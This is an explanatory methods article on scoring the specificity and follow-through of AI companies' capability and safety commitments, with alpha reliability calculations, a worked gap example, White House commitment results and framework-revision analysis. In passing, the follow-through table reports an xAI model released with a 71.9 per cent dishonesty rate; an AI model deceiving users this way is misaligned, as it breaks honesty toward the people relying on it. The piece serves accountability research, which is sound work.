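Two coders can agree often without reading carefully. Hardly any capability statement includes a consequence of failure, so coders who always answer "no" for that feature will nearly always match. Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), which uses it to check how consistently AI coders classified betting contracts, gives the formula:

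α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the coders agreed no more often than they would by chance. Suppose two coders score 12 statements on six features, so each makes 72 decisions. They disagree on six of those decisions, or 8.3 per cent. Together they answer "yes" 88 times and "no" 56 times. Two answers picked at random from these 144 would differ 47.9 per cent of the time, so alpha is 1 − 0.083/0.479, or about 0.83.

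Suppose the coders check whether each of 100 capability statements gives a consequence of failure. If they agree that 94 do not and disagree about the other six, their agreement is 94 per cent, but alpha is slightly below zero because they never agree that a consequence is present. A reviewer should therefore report alpha for each feature as well as for the whole checklist.

By the usual standard, an alpha of at least 0.80 is reliable, and one between 0.67 and 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions. *Can Large Language Models Reliably Code Qualitative Humanitarian Data?* (2026) applies this standard to 46 language models. If a feature's alpha is below 0.67, the reviewer should clarify the feature's definition and test it on new statements, since the coders may remember their old answers.

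### The formula and a worked example

For each company, the gap is:

gap = average capability score − average safety score

The overall gap is the average of the companies' gaps, so a company that publishes a hundred statements counts the same as one that publishes ten.

The example below uses twelve statements by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, one from each company on each of the four subjects. The companies made them between July 2025 and September 2026, and all were still in force at the end of that period.

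| Company | Statement | Subject | Features it has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Over 30 gigawatts for about $1.4 trillion | Infrastructure | Object, quantity, test, resources | 4 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Abilities | Object, date, resources | 3 |
| OpenAI | 30 minutes to clear an alarm or pause the activity | Security and misuse | Object, quantity, test, owner, consequence | 5 |
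| OpenAI | Slow or stop work if the risk is unacceptable | Alignment | Object, consequence | 2 |
| Anthropic | Up to a million Google chips, with over a gigawatt online in 2026 | Infrastructure | Object, date, quantity, test, resources | 5 |
| Anthropic | Automated research as soon as early 2027 | Abilities | Object, date, quantity, test | 4 |
| Anthropic | Automated red-teaming as good as its bug bounty by January 2027 | Security and misuse | Object, date, test, consequence | 4 |
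| Anthropic | Checks on training and models against Claude's Constitution by October 2026 | Alignment | Object, date, consequence | 3 |
| Meta | About one gigawatt at Prometheus in 2026 | Infrastructure | Object, date, quantity, test, resources | 5 |
| Meta | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone | Abilities | Object | 1 |
| Meta | Harder tests before deployment if a model reaches 75 per cent on hacking challenges | Security and misuse | Object, quantity, test, owner, consequence | 5 |
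| Meta | Limits on dishonest and misaligned behaviour | Alignment | Object, owner, consequence | 3 |

OpenAI averages 3.5 for both capabilities and safety, so its gap is zero. Anthropic averages 4.5 for capabilities and 3.5 for safety, a gap of one point. Meta averages 3 for capabilities and 4 for safety, a gap of minus one. The average gap across the three companies is therefore zero.

Some of these scores are debatable. A more generous coder would give Meta's limits on misaligned behaviour two more points, for their illustrative percentages and unexplained tests, and the overall gap would then be −0.33.

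The uncertainty from having so few statements is much larger. A standard 95 per cent margin is:

margin = t × √(s²<sub>C</sub>/n<sub>C</sub> + s²<sub>S</sub>/n<sub>S</sub>)

Here s² is the variance of the scores on each side, n is the number of statements on each side, and t is a multiplier that is larger for small samples. The variances are 2.27 for capabilities and 1.47 for safety, n is 6 for both, and t is about 2.24. This gives a margin of about 1.8, so the result is consistent with anything from a large gap in favour of capabilities to an equally large gap in favour of safety.

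A reviewer would need about 58 statements on each side to reduce the margin to half a point. That estimate is optimistic, because the same few people may write many of a company's statements, and such statements are less informative than independent ones. A simple way to check whether the gap depends on a single company is to leave out one company at a time. In the example, the gap is 0.5 without Meta and −0.5 without Anthropic.

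These twelve statements illustrate the arithmetic. They don't provide an estimate of the gap across the industry, because they weren't extracted using the protocol's rules.

### Choices that change the result

The subjects that a reviewer compares can matter more than the scores of individual statements.

| Comparison | Capability average | Safety average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve statements | 3.67 | 3.67 | 0 |
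| All capabilities and alignment | 3.67 | 2.67 | 1 |
| All capabilities and security or misuse | 3.67 | 4.67 | −1 |
| Abilities and all safety, with infrastructure excluded | 2.67 | 3.67 | −1 |
| Abilities and alignment | 2.67 | 2.67 | 0 |
| Infrastructure and alignment | 4.67 | 2.67 | 2 |

Even if they scored every statement correctly, a critic who compared data centres with alignment would find capability plans two points more specific, while a company that compared its future abilities with its security rules would find safety plans two points more specific. A reviewer should therefore publish all the comparisons and choose the main one in advance. Comparing future abilities with alignment is probably the best choice for judging whether companies plan for the dangers of the systems they expect to build.

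Counting repeated statements can also distort the result. Anthropic keeps old versions of its goals online, so its archive has both the February and July versions of its alignment goal. Counting both would change the overall gap only from 0 to 0.06. But if OpenAI repeated its promise to slow or stop, which scored two points, in ten blog posts and the reviewer counted every one, the repetition would make OpenAI look vaguer, lowering its safety average from 3.5 to about 2.3 and raising the overall gap to 0.41.

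### Did the companies keep their promises?

The more specific a company's plans are, the more easily outsiders could catch it breaking its word. A reviewer also needs to measure follow-through to find out whether the company kept its word.

*Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?* (2026) provides suitable rules. It classifies claims that companies made when they first sold shares to the public as delivered, partially delivered, reversed, not delivered or indeterminate. A claim counts as not delivered only if the deadline has passed and there is enough evidence that the company failed to deliver. If that evidence is missing, the claim is indeterminate.

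| Promise | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| xAI: Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026 | Not delivered | xAI missed the date |
| OpenAI: AI research intern by September 2026 | Indeterminate | OpenAI set no public test |
| OpenAI: 20 per cent of computing power for alignment by July 2027 | Indeterminate | The deadline has not passed and OpenAI has published no figures |
| xAI: dishonesty rate below 50 per cent | Reversed | xAI released a model at 71.9 per cent |
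| Anthropic: automated red-teaming | Partially delivered | Anthropic reported no results for chemical weapons |
| Anthropic: alignment goal | Partially delivered | Anthropic did less testing than it had planned, then retired the goal |

Reviewers will probably rate vague promises as indeterminate, so they should report how many promises get that rating. Otherwise a company could improve its record by making promises that nobody can check.

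### The White House commitments

Between July 2023 and July 2024, the White House secured eight voluntary commitments on AI from sixteen companies. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked what the companies had done about them. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording, and looked for evidence in documents the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, then settled disagreements with the rest of the team.

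The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent, and Apple the lowest, at 13 per cent. Companies scored worst on securing model weights, whether the average is 17 per cent, as in the study's summary, or 22.9 per cent, as in its results section. The two figures differ because the text lists Palantir among the companies that scored zero, while the detailed scores give it full marks.

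A zero in this study means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence that a company protected its weights. The company may still have protected them. Companies had not promised to publish their security arrangements, and publishing some details would help thieves. Under the rules for share-sale claims, many of these zeros would be indeterminate. The low score is better evidence that outsiders can't check the commitment than that companies broke it.

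All sixteen companies had reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces, but only five received credit in the detailed scores for reporting safety evaluations. The companies had promised to publish both kinds of information, though these reports covered existing models rather than plans.

The study also shows how vague promises make scoring less reliable. The two researchers initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the scores, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. But if about half of their initial scores were positive, as in the final results, they would have agreed about half the time by chance. Alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, would then be only about 0.5, well below the usual minimum. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording, such as a commitment to "protecting children". They recommend that future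 commitments specify a goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it.

### What a public change log makes possible

Anthropic's archive of previous goals lets a reviewer check follow-through without having saved the original pages. The company has closed seven goals and, by the same rules, fully delivered four: the data retention study, the launch of its security projects, the prototype for verifying model outputs and the proposals for policymakers. It partially delivered the other three, including its mock secure research environment, for which it did less work on physical security than planned. Its follow-through rate was therefore 57 per cent if only complete results count, or 100 per cent if partial ones count too.

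The log also shows which deadlines changed. A reviewer who saw only the latest version would record the first phase of the mock environment as on time, although Anthropic had postponed it by four and a half months. However, the outcomes are mostly Anthropic's own descriptions, and several of the goals required little more than writing a document.

Safety frameworks rarely have such a clear record. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 published versions of twelve developers' frameworks, along with the companies' explanations of each revision. It traced 710 commitments from one version to the next and looked for material changes, such as a different threshold, a weaker obligation or a new consequence. It then asked whether someone who read only the company's explanation would know that the commitment had changed, and in which direction.

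Companies failed to identify 64 per cent of the material changes. They mentioned about half of these only in general terms, for example by saying that they had made their safeguards less prescriptive, and did not mention the rest at all. They failed to identify 70 per cent of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52 per cent of those that strengthened one.

In its February 2026 rewrite, for example, Anthropic openly gave up its unilateral pledge to pause, but Zhu found that the company did not fully identify 58 of the 86 material changes. One change it left out was that it had dropped a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

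The best remedy is a redline, a copy of the document that marks every edit. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February rewrite. Zhu checked one of these redlines in full and found that it showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. California already requires companies to justify revisions, but they can do so without listing what they changed.

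Zhu's percentages depend on the unit of counting. When Zhu counted changes by section instead of by individual commitment, the share that companies had failed to identify fell from 64 to 49 per cent. The percentages also depend on AI coders, because no other person independently coded the changes.

### How the measurement could go wrong

Companies could learn to word their plans to satisfy the checklist. Bingler and colleagues cite research showing that companies adjust the wording of their reports when they know algorithms will process them. An AI company could similarly write a promise that has all six features but would do almost nothing for safety, such as "By 1 March our safety team will hold four one-hour meetings about alignment, publish the minutes, and publish an apology if it holds fewer."

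Election pledges have a milder version of this problem. Thomson and colleagues found that governing parties at least partly kept 89 per cent of their pledges to leave things as they were. The researchers excluded those pledges from their main analysis because their hypotheses concerned promises to change something. The White House study has a similar weakness. Its highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated content, is high partly because companies that made no audio or image models got credit automatically.

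A reviewer can have experts rate how much each promise would reduce the risk if the company kept it, without showing them the specificity scores. The reviewer should then report the gap for the important promises separately. Multiplying the specificity and risk-reduction ratings into a single score would be a mistake, because a vague promise that is vital could then get the same score as an exact promise that is minor.

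A redacted passage in a safety plan might hide a date, a number or nothing useful, so the reviewer should calculate the score twice, first assuming the passage contains none of the missing features and then assuming it contains as many as it could. A statement with three visible features and a redaction that could hide up to two more would score between three and five. If the gap remains positive with the higher safety scores, redaction alone can't explain it.

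Bias can affect both human and AI coders. Someone who already believes that companies neglect safety may look harder for a missing date in a safety plan than in a product announcement. The reviewer could recruit one coder who expects a gap and one who doubts it, and hide the companies' names from both. The coders would still be able to tell from the wording which statements are about safety.

AI coders cost less than human ones, but they come from some of the companies under review. Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help code frameworks that included Anthropic's own. The other coders were also Claude models, so they could share the same biases. Agreement between AI coders is also not enough to show that they are right. *What Prediction Markets Can See* used coders from two model families and compared samples of their work with human answers. The AI coders agreed well with each other on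 all three categories, but on one category their agreement with the human answers, measured by alpha, was only 0.417. Alpha was 0.772 on a later, fresh sample.

### What confidential access would add

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes that outside auditors verify companies' safety claims using "deep, secure access to non-public information". Such an auditor could best measure specificity by scoring the public and private versions of the same plan. If a company's public alignment plan scored one and its private plan scored five, secrecy would explain most of the vagueness. If both scored one, the company would not have a specific plan. The auditor could publish both scores without revealing the private plan.

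For a fair comparison, the auditor would also need the company's private capability plans. A company may set exact internal targets for its next model and never announce them. If the auditor compared the private safety plan with only the public capability plans, the gap would look smaller than it is.

An auditor with access could also check whether companies did what they said they would. The auditor could count how often OpenAI's staff obeyed the 30-minute rule, or measure how much computing power a company gave its alignment researchers, which would have settled the dispute over OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge.

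The public would still have to trust the auditor. A company that can veto publication or redact the evidence can weaken even a good audit, so the company and the auditor should agree in advance that the auditor will publish the scores whatever they are. The auditor should also give the private statements to a second coder to score, and should publish the alpha, which measures how closely the coders agree. Readers could then judge how consistent the scoring was without reading the plans.
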